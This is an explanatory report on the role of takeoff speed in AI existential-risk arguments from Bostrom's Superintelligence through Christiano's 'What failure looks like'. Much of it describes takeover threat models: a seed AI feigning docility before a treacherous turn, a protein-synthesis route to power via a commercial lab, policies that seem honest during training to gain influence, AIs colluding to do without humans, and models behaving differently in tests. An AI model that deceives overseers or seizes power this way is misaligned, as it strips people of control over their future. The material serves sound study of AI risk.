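# Takeoff speed in the main arguments for AI existential risk since 2014

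## What takeoff speed means

Takeoff is the transition from a lower level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. Many authors have argued that this transition could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They disagree about whether the danger depends on the transition being quick.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put speed near the centre of the case for AI existential risk. He argued that a machine could improve itself so rapidly that it would come to dominate the world before anyone could react. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of an online reading guide to the book, he thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy,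 set out a six-premise argument for catastrophe from AI. He listed five dramatic claims about takeoff from the earlier literature but assumed none of them, because he thought serious risks could arise without them.

People who followed the debate have interpreted this change differently. The philosopher Will MacAskill said on a podcast that many of the most prominent people were no longer pushing Bostrom's arguments. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his remark but describes a smaller change, in which people became less confident that progress would jump while keeping the basic assumptions. Carlsmith also saw some drift in the arguments, but thought their basic thrust had been fairly constant.

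*AI takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a "hard takeoff" as a fast, abrupt and local expansion over minutes, days or months. Speed, abruptness and locality are separate properties, but someone who stops arguing for one of them can appear to have abandoned all three.

This report uses Carlsmith's definitions of alignment and power-seeking. An AI system is misaligned if flaws in its objectives lead it to behave in ways its designers did not intend, and aligned if its objectives do not lead to such behaviour. A trading program that misjudges a share price is therefore incompetent but not misaligned. A misaligned system seeks power when it actively tries to gain or keep power that its designers did not intend it to have. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that runs an electricity grid and, because its objectives are faulty, supplies only one of two towns during certain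 storms. This program is misaligned and could be very harmful, but it does not threaten the whole human future. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to get more processing power.

### Five claims about takeoff

Carlsmith's five claims are these:

- A fast takeoff takes little calendar time. Bostrom's version lasts minutes, hours or days. He counted months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow.
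- A discontinuous takeoff runs much faster than extrapolation from past progress would have predicted.
- A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor or one AI with far more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else.
- An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI's contribution to AI research makes capability grow explosively. Many systems may take part.
- Recursive self-improvement is a particular AI system improving itself, then using the improvement to improve itself again.

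Speed and discontinuity are the easiest to confuse, but a takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The first ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about 54 months, and the next ten take less than six. An analyst who had noticed the shrinking intervals would have predicted this and would call the takeoff fast and continuous. Another analyst might call the same curve discontinuous because he had assumed one doubling a year and expected the second thousandfold gain to take a decade.

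So a claim of discontinuity always depends on which trend one extrapolates. Economic history has the same ambiguity. As *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out, world output over the last 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, yet on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks sudden. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to be a further, faster step along that curve. His view has been called "slow takeoff", which is misleading because such growth eventually becomes very fast.

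The essay also draws on the history of weapons. Early guns were worse than crossbows and overtook them through many separate inventions. Progress sped up greatly during the industrial revolution but never jumped. Nuclear weapons were different because a chain reaction is physically impossible until a number of breakthroughs are all in place, so a project can work for years with nothing to show and then have a bomb. Whether AI resembles the gun or the bomb depends on the technology and can't be determined from how many days or years the transition takes.

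Concentration of capability is also separate from takeoff speed. A dozen firms that use similar methods and hire one another's staff could all pass from modest to alarming capability within a year, with none of them far ahead. A single government that controlled the supply of advanced chips might build up an unmatchable lead over thirty years. That takeoff would be concentrated but slow on Bostrom's scale.

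The two claims about feedback, intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement, differ in who does the improving. An intelligence explosion could happen without any system changing its own code, if many AI systems across many laboratories helped human researchers design the next generation, which then helped design the one after. Recursive self-improvement need not cause an explosion. If a system makes itself 10 percent better, then 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, with each gain half the size of the last, it will never become more than about 21 percent better than it began. Carlsmith insists that anyone who claims a feedback loop will explode rather than level off must give a reason.

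A takeoff can be fast even without a feedback loop in which AI does AI research. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes a "computing overhang", which Carlsmith, following Bostrom, calls a hardware overhang. If computing power gets cheaper for decades before anyone finds the algorithms for human-like intelligence, the world will already be full of machines that can run them. People could then copy the new AI across those machines until the copies outnumbered humanity, and each copy might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

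### Where the idea came from

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good opens the paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, so the paper is not mainly a warning. In the passage describing the explosion, he does not say how long it would take or whether one machine or many would carry it forward.

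That last question was the subject of a long argument in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts; "foom" is slang for an AI very quickly improving its own capabilities. Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI would differ from earlier kinds of progress. Natural selection shapes genes, but genes hardly ever change how natural selection works. Scientists improve their theories and instruments, but with the brains they were born with. An AI that understood its own design could rewrite the intelligence making the improvements. He expected such a system either to make little progress, if it was below some threshold of ability, or to improve very quickly once it had crossed that threshold.

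Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1968 Engelbart's team first showed the public the computer mouse, along with working hypertext and video conferencing, which it had built partly to help it build better tools. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never came to dominate an industry. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Leaks of information and shared standards also keep competitors close together. He thought this was why the winners in farming and industry dominated far less completely than the winner at the origin of life, which left no trace of any rival form.

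Hanson accepted that a takeoff might be fast but doubted that it would be concentrated. He thought historical trends gave reason to watch for a transition, lasting several years, to a world growth rate a hundred or a thousand times higher. "The real sticking point," he wrote, "seems to be locality." He could picture the whole AI sector growing very quickly, but he found it hard to picture one project getting far ahead of the others.

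Yudkowsky had two replies. The first was that his core argument did not require a one-week takeoff and would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson objected that two years might give the world time to notice the AI and destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that this would still be a local takeoff, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. His second reply was that Hanson had left out a weak point in his position. Yudkowsky said it is easier to argue that AIs will keep pace with one another than that humans will keep pace with AIs, and that a group of AIs with no concern for people might agree to do without them. Hanson thought this underrated the institutions that AIs would need to keep peace among themselves.

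Hanson and Yudkowsky continued to disagree after their blog posts. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* records that the motion of their in-person debate again concerned whether first movers would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, opens with Good's passage but has a separate section on local and distributed explosions, a distinction the passage had left open.

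### Kept, demoted or dropped

Six works trace the main line of argument from 2014 to 2025:

- Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014), a book.
- Paul Christiano, *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), an essay.
- Richard Ngo, *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), a series of essays.
- Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster.
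- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers.

A takeoff claim can appear in all six arguments but matter in only some, so a better test than counting mentions is to remove the claim and see what changes. If the conclusion no longer follows, the author kept the claim. If the conclusion still follows but its probability changes, the author demoted the claim. If nothing changes, the author dropped it.

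The test only works on a fixed conclusion. In the 2008 debate, for example, the argument that a single AI takes over the world fails without concentration. But in his reply about AIs acting as a group, Yudkowsky tried to show, without assuming a single winner, that humans lose control of their future to AI. For the six works, the relevant conclusion is the broader one that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

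A demoted claim can still matter a great deal, even though the argument works without it. If a claim raised the probability of catastrophe from 5 percent to 50, it would change what any sensible government did about AI. An author can also drop a claim without denying it. Carlsmith, for example, declines to assume a fast takeoff but does not thereby predict a slow one.

Each of the five claims has to be judged separately, because an author can keep one and drop another in the same text. Yudkowsky came close to doing this in his exchange with Hanson over the two-year takeoff. He could give up a takeoff measured in days or weeks and still think his argument sound, so he at most demoted that degree of speed. But when he answered the objection that two years would give the world time to intervene, he relied on one project staying ahead, and out of reach, throughout.

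## Bostrom's 2014 argument from rapid self-improvement

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky needed one project to stay ahead of all the others. Bostrom tried to explain how that could happen. His argument runs through chapters 4 to 8 of *Superintelligence* and has five steps:

1. Once a machine matches a human in general intelligence, it will probably become far more intelligent than all of humanity within minutes, months or a few years.
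2. If that happens quickly, the leading project will probably finish before its rivals can catch up.
3. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.
4. A superintelligent AI with such an advantage would probably use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.
5. Unless people have taken special care over the AI's goals, it will have reasons to take the resources that humans live on, and humanity could quickly become extinct.

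Bostrom hedges all of these steps, and he warns in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong.

### How long a takeoff might last

For Bostrom, a takeoff begins when a machine reaches the "human baseline", meaning that its general intellectual ability roughly equals that of an ordinary adult with access to the information and technology of a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", when the machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. The takeoff doesn't include the time needed to reach the human baseline, so someone could expect that to take a century and still expect the takeoff to take a week.

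He sorted takeoffs by duration because duration limits what people can do about them:

- In a slow takeoff (decades or centuries), governments can negotiate treaties, train new experts and try one approach after another. Most early preparations would become obsolete as people found better ones.
- In a moderate takeoff (months or years), people can respond, but only with the institutions and security systems they already have.
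- In a fast takeoff (minutes, hours or days), people have almost no time to deliberate, so their fate depends on what they prepared beforehand. They might not notice anything unusual until it was too late.

Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive, and therefore fast or moderate. This range runs from minutes to several years, with an AI that takes over the world in an afternoon at the fast end. Judging by history, a slow takeoff seems most likely. Bostrom acknowledged that such a large and rapid change has no precedent "outside myth and religion", and that even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries.

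### The growth equation

Bostrom wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence and t is time. O is optimization power, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Doubling O doubles the rate of improvement, and doubling R halves it. Bostrom had no units for these quantities and called the equation qualitative.

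Optimization power comes from the AI itself, from the project that runs it and from the rest of the world, including the companies that make better chips. At first the AI contributes very little. Bostrom expected the outside effort to grow once a system reached human level, because success would attract researchers and money. Eventually the AI might contribute more than the project and the rest of the world combined, a point he called the crossover. After the crossover, any gain in the AI's intelligence also substantially increases the effort going into its next improvement.

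How far this feedback goes depends on recalcitrance. In the table below, I starts at 1 and every constant is 1. In the last three rows, the AI supplies all the optimization power and uses all its intelligence to improve itself, so O equals I.

| O | R | dI/dt | Intelligence at time t | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | 1 | 1 + t | 9 | 99 |
| I | constant | I | eᵗ | 2.3 | 4.6 |
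| I | 1/I | I² | 1/(1 − t) | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| I | I² | 1/I | √(1 + 2t) | 49.5 | about 5,000 |

If effort and recalcitrance are both constant, intelligence grows by the same amount in each unit of time. If the AI does the work of improving itself and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential.

If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, each gain makes the AI a better researcher and makes the next gain easier to find. The growth rate is then I divided by 1/I, or I². Intelligence reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and the formula goes to infinity at t = 1. No real machine could follow the curve that far, because recalcitrance would rise as the machine approached the physical limits of computation.

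If recalcitrance rises as I², intelligence grows at a rate of I divided by I², or 1/I. Once the AI is a hundred times as intelligent as it was at the start, it improves at a hundredth of its original rate.

The equation also doesn't specify the length of one unit of time. It could be a day or a century, so exponential growth could still be slow. Bostrom gave separate reasons for expecting a short unit. Software improvements happen at electronic speeds, and he thought the doubling time might be seconds in some scenarios. Improvements that required new factories would take longer.

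In one numerical example, he supposed that before the crossover a roughly constant amount of human effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months, about the rate computing had achieved through better chips and software. If constant effort produces exponential growth, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. If recalcitrance keeps falling this way after the crossover, and the AI adds its own growing effort to that of the humans, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. The AI becomes a thousand times more capable just before 18 months after the crossover, and the formula reaches infinity at 18 months.

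The weak point in this example is the assumption of constant effort. If the effort put into computing grew as fast as capability did, the same history fits a recalcitrance that did not fall. Growth after the crossover would then be exponential and would not reach infinity at month 18. Bostrom offered the example only as an illustration, but much of the later work on takeoff has tried to measure this relation between research effort and progress, called a returns parameter.

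### Why recalcitrance might be low

Bostrom thought recalcitrance was high for most ways of raising intelligence. Better diets have already produced most of their gains outside the poorest countries, and a vast effort to improve organisations and networks raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Genetic selection might achieve more, but only after the children had grown up. He expected recalcitrance to be low for machines around the human level, and considered algorithms, content and hardware separately.

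Bostrom found algorithms the hardest to judge. Human-level AI might need only one more insight, in which case the AI would jump from below human level to far above it when somebody had the idea. An AI might also contain a general reasoner that adds nothing as long as its answers are worse than those of the system's specialised routines. Programmers could improve the reasoner for some time without improving the system. Once the reasoner overtook the routines, the whole system would start to improve as quickly as the reasoner did. Bostrom also used Yudkowsky's point that people see a wide gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein, although the two are almost indistinguishable when compared with mice and chimpanzees. An AI that had slowly passed the chimpanzee's level might therefore cross the whole human range in a month or so.

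Bostrom used "content" to mean what a system knows. He imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a University of Washington research program that worked with 500 million web pages. At first the machine would know so little that, despite its speed, it would be only about as capable as a person. Within a few weeks it would have mastered everything in the Library of Congress. Bostrom called this supply of ready-made knowledge a content overhang, by analogy with the hardware overhang.

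The gain from adding hardware depends on how much the first human-level system already uses. If it runs on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power. If it needs a supercomputer, scaling it up would cost far more. Custom chips might improve performance by another factor of ten or a hundred. Bostrom granted that the first system might well come from a large project using expensive machines, at a time when chips had stopped getting cheaper. Partly for this reason, he did not rule out a slow takeoff.

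These arguments describe ways recalcitrance could be low. Apart from the remarks on cost, they give readers little basis for estimating how likely any of these ways is.

### From a head start to a catastrophe

Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed to judge how far ahead a leading project might be. The second country was behind by about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. A takeoff of a few days would fit inside any of these gaps, so two projects would be very unlikely to go through one at the same time. Several projects would almost certainly overlap in a slow takeoff, and they might or might not in a moderate one.

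A project can still win by a wide margin when its takeoff overlaps with a rival's. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three months after it. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12. By then its rival has been in takeoff for six months, but it won't reach even the crossover until month 15. Bostrom compared the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens as soon as the first one reaches the top and starts downhill.

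Rivals could shrink the lead by copying and spying, and so could governments, which would probably take over any project they thought was close to a takeoff. Bostrom replied that officials might not see a takeoff coming, and that a follower too far behind may be unable to use what it copies. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

He then asked whether a winner would use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. In 1946 it proposed to place nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin refused. Bostrom thought that human powers hold back for reasons that might not apply to an AI. War is hugely expensive, conspirators fear one another, and people seldom stake everything they have for a chance of doubling it. A single AI has no fellow conspirators and may care about resources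 without limit. With a large enough technological lead, it could also disarm everyone with little loss to itself.

Bostrom's takeover scenario begins with a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own intelligence. Programmers help it until it becomes better at AI design than they are, and it then improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent. At that point it prepares in secret, perhaps pretending to be docile, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky in which the AI works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory and persuades someone to mix the vials that come back. The mixture forms a primitive machine that builds better ones. Bostrom considers the details unknowable and thinks a superintelligence would find a better plan.

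None of this would be a catastrophe if the AI's goals matched people's. Bostrom gave two reasons for doubting that they would. According to his orthogonality thesis, high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and building a machine to calculate the digits of pi is technically much easier than building one to promote human welfare. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals give an AI the same reasons to acquire resources and remove threats. Humans could be a threat to a machine that calculates pi, and their atoms could be a resource for it.

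Testing might not reveal that an AI has bad goals. While it is weak, such an AI does best by behaving well, since its makers will then trust it and release it. It changes its behaviour only once it is strong enough to win, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. His example is set after decades of increasingly capable AI. Driverless trucks and military drones cause fewer accidents as they get smarter, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. That holds only until an AI is strong enough to gain by behaving badly.

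### Objections to the takeoff argument

Katja Grace, the researcher who ran the reading group behind *Superintelligence 6*, reconstructed the argument there in ten steps. To make it work, she had to add assumptions Bostrom had not stated, such as that recalcitrance would not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. She thought his case was weak, but she didn't claim that his conclusion was false.

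Grace doubted that the overhangs would still exist when a machine reached human level. A machine that can read at enormous speed will presumably have read most of the internet by then, since its makers would have taught it to read that way. A project that can buy cheap, useful hardware will presumably have bought it already. Grace was largely right about content, because developers train language models on a large share of the internet's text long before the models match people at everything. One participant replied that a system below human level might be unable to use these resources at all and then suddenly become able to, but conceded that the sudden change would need explaining. A better reply, about hardware, is that training a large AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a project can use the machines that trained the AI to run a great many copies afterwards.

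Grace was also sceptical about the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its own staff spend half a percent of their working time searching. The company saves 0.05 percent of its labour, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. For the feedback to matter, a project's products would have to do a large part of the project's own work, and Grace found that hard to picture. Projects attract extra money and talent all the time, yet they don't come close to contributing as much to their own progress as the rest of the world does. The reply is that AI might do much more of a researcher's work than a search engine does, but Bostrom never estimated how much it would have to do, or when.

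Grace's test of whether more money speeds up research was less persuasive. Public funding for renewable energy jumped after the 1979 oil crisis, yet the measures of progress she looked at showed little response, and some were almost straight lines. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) repeats this as a serious doubt about the link between effort and progress. But it is a single example, as Grace acknowledged, and spending on wind and solar power is a poor guide to what happens when the researchers themselves become software.

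Other critics argued that recalcitrance would rise. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) assumed that both optimization power and recalcitrance grow in proportion to intelligence, so the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly, with no explosion. Benthall was wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discusses how easy improvements run out, and he says a fast takeoff is possible even if recalcitrance rises moderately, provided that optimization power grows quickly enough. This is consistent with the equation. If optimization power equals intelligence and recalcitrance rises only as the square root of intelligence, growth still accelerates, and intelligence rises from 1 to 100 by t = 18, compared with t = 99 under linear growth. Linear growth could also be fast, since the equation doesn't specify the unit of time.

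Benthall then asked how an AI could improve at prediction, which he considered essential to intelligence. He modelled a reasoner that starts with some beliefs and updates them on evidence by the rules of probability. It can improve by calculating more accurately, until its calculations are exact, and by running faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to change the beliefs it held before seeing any evidence. Any further improvement requires better hardware or more data, both of which come from outside the reasoner. He concluded that people worried about AI should focus on who controls data.

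All of this is true of a system that has already reached its limits, but Benthall doesn't show that the first human-level AI would be near them. If its software were a thousand times less efficient than the best possible software, it could improve enormously before the limit mattered. Bostrom also expected an AI to find plenty of hardware and data. So the model is a good argument against unlimited growth by an AI that can't acquire outside resources, but a much weaker one against the AI that Bostrom described, and Benthall himself said that it was not decisive.

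Brundage also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that intelligence might reach a limit because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. This could explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite having bigger brains than humans. Computers might then become as clever as people, with quicker access to knowledge, and go no further. Bengio presented this as a hypothesis and thought nobody knew enough to do more than guess. Even if he was right, machines no cleverer than people could still run faster and in much larger numbers.

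*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an online essay from 2018, argues that Bostrom's reasons for a fast takeoff are circular. In his scenario where a general reasoner overtakes specialised routines, takeoff is fast only if the reasoner is already improving very fast. Similarly, a narrow gap in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein does not mean that an AI would cross it quickly. One reader replied that wider gaps should at least tend to take longer to cross, which is reasonable but does not establish a takeoff of days or weeks. The essay is mostly right on this point, because Bostrom described mechanisms that would turn rapid research into a rapid takeoff but gave less reason to think the research would be so rapid before AI was doing it.

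The same essay objects that a superintelligence would need new technology to take over the world, and that new technology requires experiments, prototypes, factories and permits. Thinking faster does not speed up chemical reactions or construction. A reader who had Yudkowsky's protein scenario in mind replied that self-replicating machines could start from a tiny amount of material and double about every 100 seconds. But someone would have to design and test those machines first.

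This objection mainly concerns what happens after takeoff. Bostrom defines takeoff as ending when the machine becomes strongly superintelligent, and his takeover scenario allows for a period of hidden preparation after that. An AI could therefore complete takeoff in a week but need several years to turn its intelligence into power. Bostrom's argument would still hold if the AI could stay hidden for that long, but otherwise rivals and governments would have time to respond, which a fast takeoff was supposed to prevent.

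Hanson still doubted that one project could get far ahead of the others. In his response to the book, which Brundage quotes, he said that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Bostrom's comparison with cyclists shows how a lead would grow if one project passed the crossover first, but it assumes that a single project can do that much of its own improving.

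### What remains without a fast takeoff

If the takeoff lasts thirty years, Bostrom's second step becomes much weaker, because he thought that several projects would then very probably go through it at the same time. A leader could still pull away if growth were slow for most of that period and very quick at the end, as one does in his one-year example. His argument needs a takeoff that is quick compared with the leader's head start, which can be long. By the removal test, a takeoff of minutes or days was already unnecessary to Bostrom's argument, though it makes the catastrophe more probable.

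The same is true of recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion. They are his main reasons for expecting a fast takeoff, but an overhang could also cause one. Discontinuity matters even less. The missing insight would produce a jump, but his 18-month example starts from an ordinary trend and accelerates smoothly.

In chapter 8, Bostrom lists first-mover advantage, orthogonality and instrumental convergence as the three ideas behind the case for catastrophe. Without a first-mover advantage, no single AI's goals would decide the future. A treacherous turn can follow a slow takeoff as easily as a fast one, but only if the AI eventually becomes strong enough to defeat everyone who would oppose it, including other AIs.

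In chapter 11, Bostrom considered a world with many superintelligent agents. He began with an economic scenario, close to Hanson's work, with little regulation, strong property rights and a fairly rapid arrival of cheap digital minds. Machines that could do almost any job at low cost would push wages below what a human needs to live. He compared human workers to horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s, and many of the surplus animals went to meatpackers.

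Unlike horses, humans can own capital. Its owners receive about 30 percent of the world's income, and in this scenario they would receive nearly all of a far larger total. Even small savings could become a fortune, and Bostrom thought a single country might be able to support everyone on Earth with the share of its income that many countries now spend on foreign aid.

Bostrom was less confident about the longer run. Digital minds can copy themselves in minutes, so their population could grow until it used up the available hardware and most of them lived at subsistence level. People who kept their property might still get richer, but perhaps more slowly than machines that could manage investments better. He also thought a world with many powers might not last, and he considered how a singleton could form later, for example through a second transition or by treaty.

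Bostrom still saw serious dangers in a world where no single power dominates, including mass destitution and a future of bare subsistence. These come mainly from competition and copying rather than from an AI that seizes power in pursuit of the wrong goal. The hopeful part of his economic scenario also assumes that powerful machines keep respecting human property. If they agreed among themselves to stop, the result would be the scenario Yudkowsky had put to Hanson, in which a group of AIs does without people. Because Bostrom assumes this won't happen, the removal test shows that his argument from misalignment still depends on concentration of power.

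Bostrom still thinks AI will develop rapidly, as he told Gulan Media (2026) when asked whether the danger now lay in a sudden breakthrough or in a slow accumulation of power that society stops questioning. He also said that leading AI models could now work out that they might have reason to behave differently in a test than in actual use, which is the beginning of a problem he had described in theory in 2014.

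Bostrom has since changed his emphasis on whether to hurry to build superintelligence. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes a working paper in which he compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, on the grounds that large numbers of people are already dying without it. The working paper is about when to build superintelligence, which is a separate question from how long a takeoff would last.

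## Christiano and Ngo on risk under gradual progress

Bostrom's argument from misalignment needs one AI to get far ahead of everyone else. Paul Christiano thought this probably wouldn't happen but was still worried. In 2018 he defended gradual progress in his essay "Takeoff Speeds", and a year later he described two ways people could lose control of a world with no single winner. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of their later debate, presents Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side.

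### A slow takeoff in economic terms

Bostrom measured takeoff from the human baseline to strong superintelligence, but it would be hard to say when a machine reached either point. Christiano based his definition on world output, which is easier to measure. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes him as defining a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Christiano also expected output to double over a complete eight-year period before it first doubled within two years.

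The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, since output also doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling. If world output grows by 20 percent a year for four years and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff is slow, because output slightly more than doubled in the first four years. If output instead grows by 3 percent a year for three years, by 10 percent in the fourth, and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff is fast, because output rose by only a fifth in the first four years. Output doubles in the fifth year in both cases, but in the first case AI has already changed the world a great deal by then.

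Even the slow case is extraordinary by historical standards. At 3 percent a year, roughly the recent rate, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires global growth of about 19 percent a year, nearly twice what China averaged during its long boom. Bostrom would have called a transition of a few years moderate. In Carlsmith's terms, Christiano mainly denied a discontinuity.

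The name "slow takeoff" is misleading about timing as well as speed. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people will predictably think it means powerful AI is a long way off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A smooth takeoff can arrive sooner than a sharp one. If weaker AI is already speeding up research and investment, the world may reach a given level of capability earlier than if little had happened before the final breakthrough.

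Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first. He also argued that a somewhat worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do well across the whole range of intellectual tasks, would have almost as large an effect as AGI itself. He concluded that before anyone builds an AI that can make the economy grow by 100 percent a year, someone will have built one that can make it grow by perhaps 50 percent. He thought this reasoning had an excellent record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

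Christiano answered most of the opposing arguments by looking for a weaker version of the supposed cause of the jump that would come before it. If AGI could improve itself, a worse AGI could also improve itself, more slowly. If scaling up a trained model would cause a jump, someone would have scaled up a worse model earlier. This reply works only if the weaker version is useful, which his opponents doubted.

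Christiano thought the comparison with chimpanzees was the best argument against his view. Chimpanzees are closely related to humans but have no science or industry. If an AI just short of human ability were like a chimpanzee, it would earn its owners little, and a small further improvement would suddenly make it enormously valuable. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas engineers will select AI for usefulness at every stage.

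According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He put the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined at perhaps 10 to 20 percent.

Economic output can lag behind AI capability because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. If superintelligence arrived two years after the first really useful AI, the economy would have had no time for a four-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's economic definition even if capability had risen smoothly throughout. People could also lose control of AI before growth figures showed anything unusual, so the definition is better for settling a bet about economic growth than for judging when the danger begins.

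### Losing control without a single winner

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano said that AI catastrophe would probably not match the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He offered two other scenarios, both of which assume that people have already deployed AI widely.

The first scenario starts from the difference between goals that people can measure and goals they can't. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Likewise, a police force can measure reported crime more easily than the crime it prevents. Institutions already tend to pursue what they can measure, and machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can search a huge number of strategies for whichever raises the score.

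For a time the results are good, but then improving the measures stops improving the things they stand for. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. When investors try to use their wealth to affect the world, their advisers persuade them that they have succeeded. People notice some of these problems and correct the measures, but eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning. People must then automate the corrections too, and the automated systems that make them also pursue something measurable. A country that slows down falls behind its competitors economically and militarily.

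Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and many people are in fact getting richer. He conceded that educated people could reasonably disagree about whether the purposes of AI systems were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. This makes the scenario more believable but harder to classify. It is an existential catastrophe only if human influence never recovers and the resulting future is much worse than one people would have chosen.

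His second scenario is more violent. Training tries out an immense number of policies, which are ways of turning observations into actions, and keeps those that perform well. If some of these policies understand the world and want influence, training will keep them alongside policies that simply want to do the job, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest doesn't solve this, because it makes seeming honest the best way to gain influence.

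The weakest point in the argument is how often training would produce influence-seeking policies, and Christiano said he didn't know. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a policy gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have it. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to avoid it.

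Early on, influence-seeking systems behave well because good behaviour benefits them. Some still fail, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Such a failure could be a warning shot, meaning misaligned power-seeking by a system weak enough for people to catch and correct. But Christiano pointed out that if people become good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Meanwhile, society grows more dependent on automation, until it could no longer recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the systems gain more by defecting than by cooperating. A war or a serious cyberattack might start the collapse, with each failure pushing other systems into conditions they weren't trained for. The collapse might also involve no visible destruction, as when generals issue an order and find that an automated army ignores it.

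In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described how people reach the point of no return by delegating. Once they have handed the world's work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they have built a collective much more powerful than themselves. People then have no one else to do the work, and almost all of the AIs doing it would oppose people taking it back.

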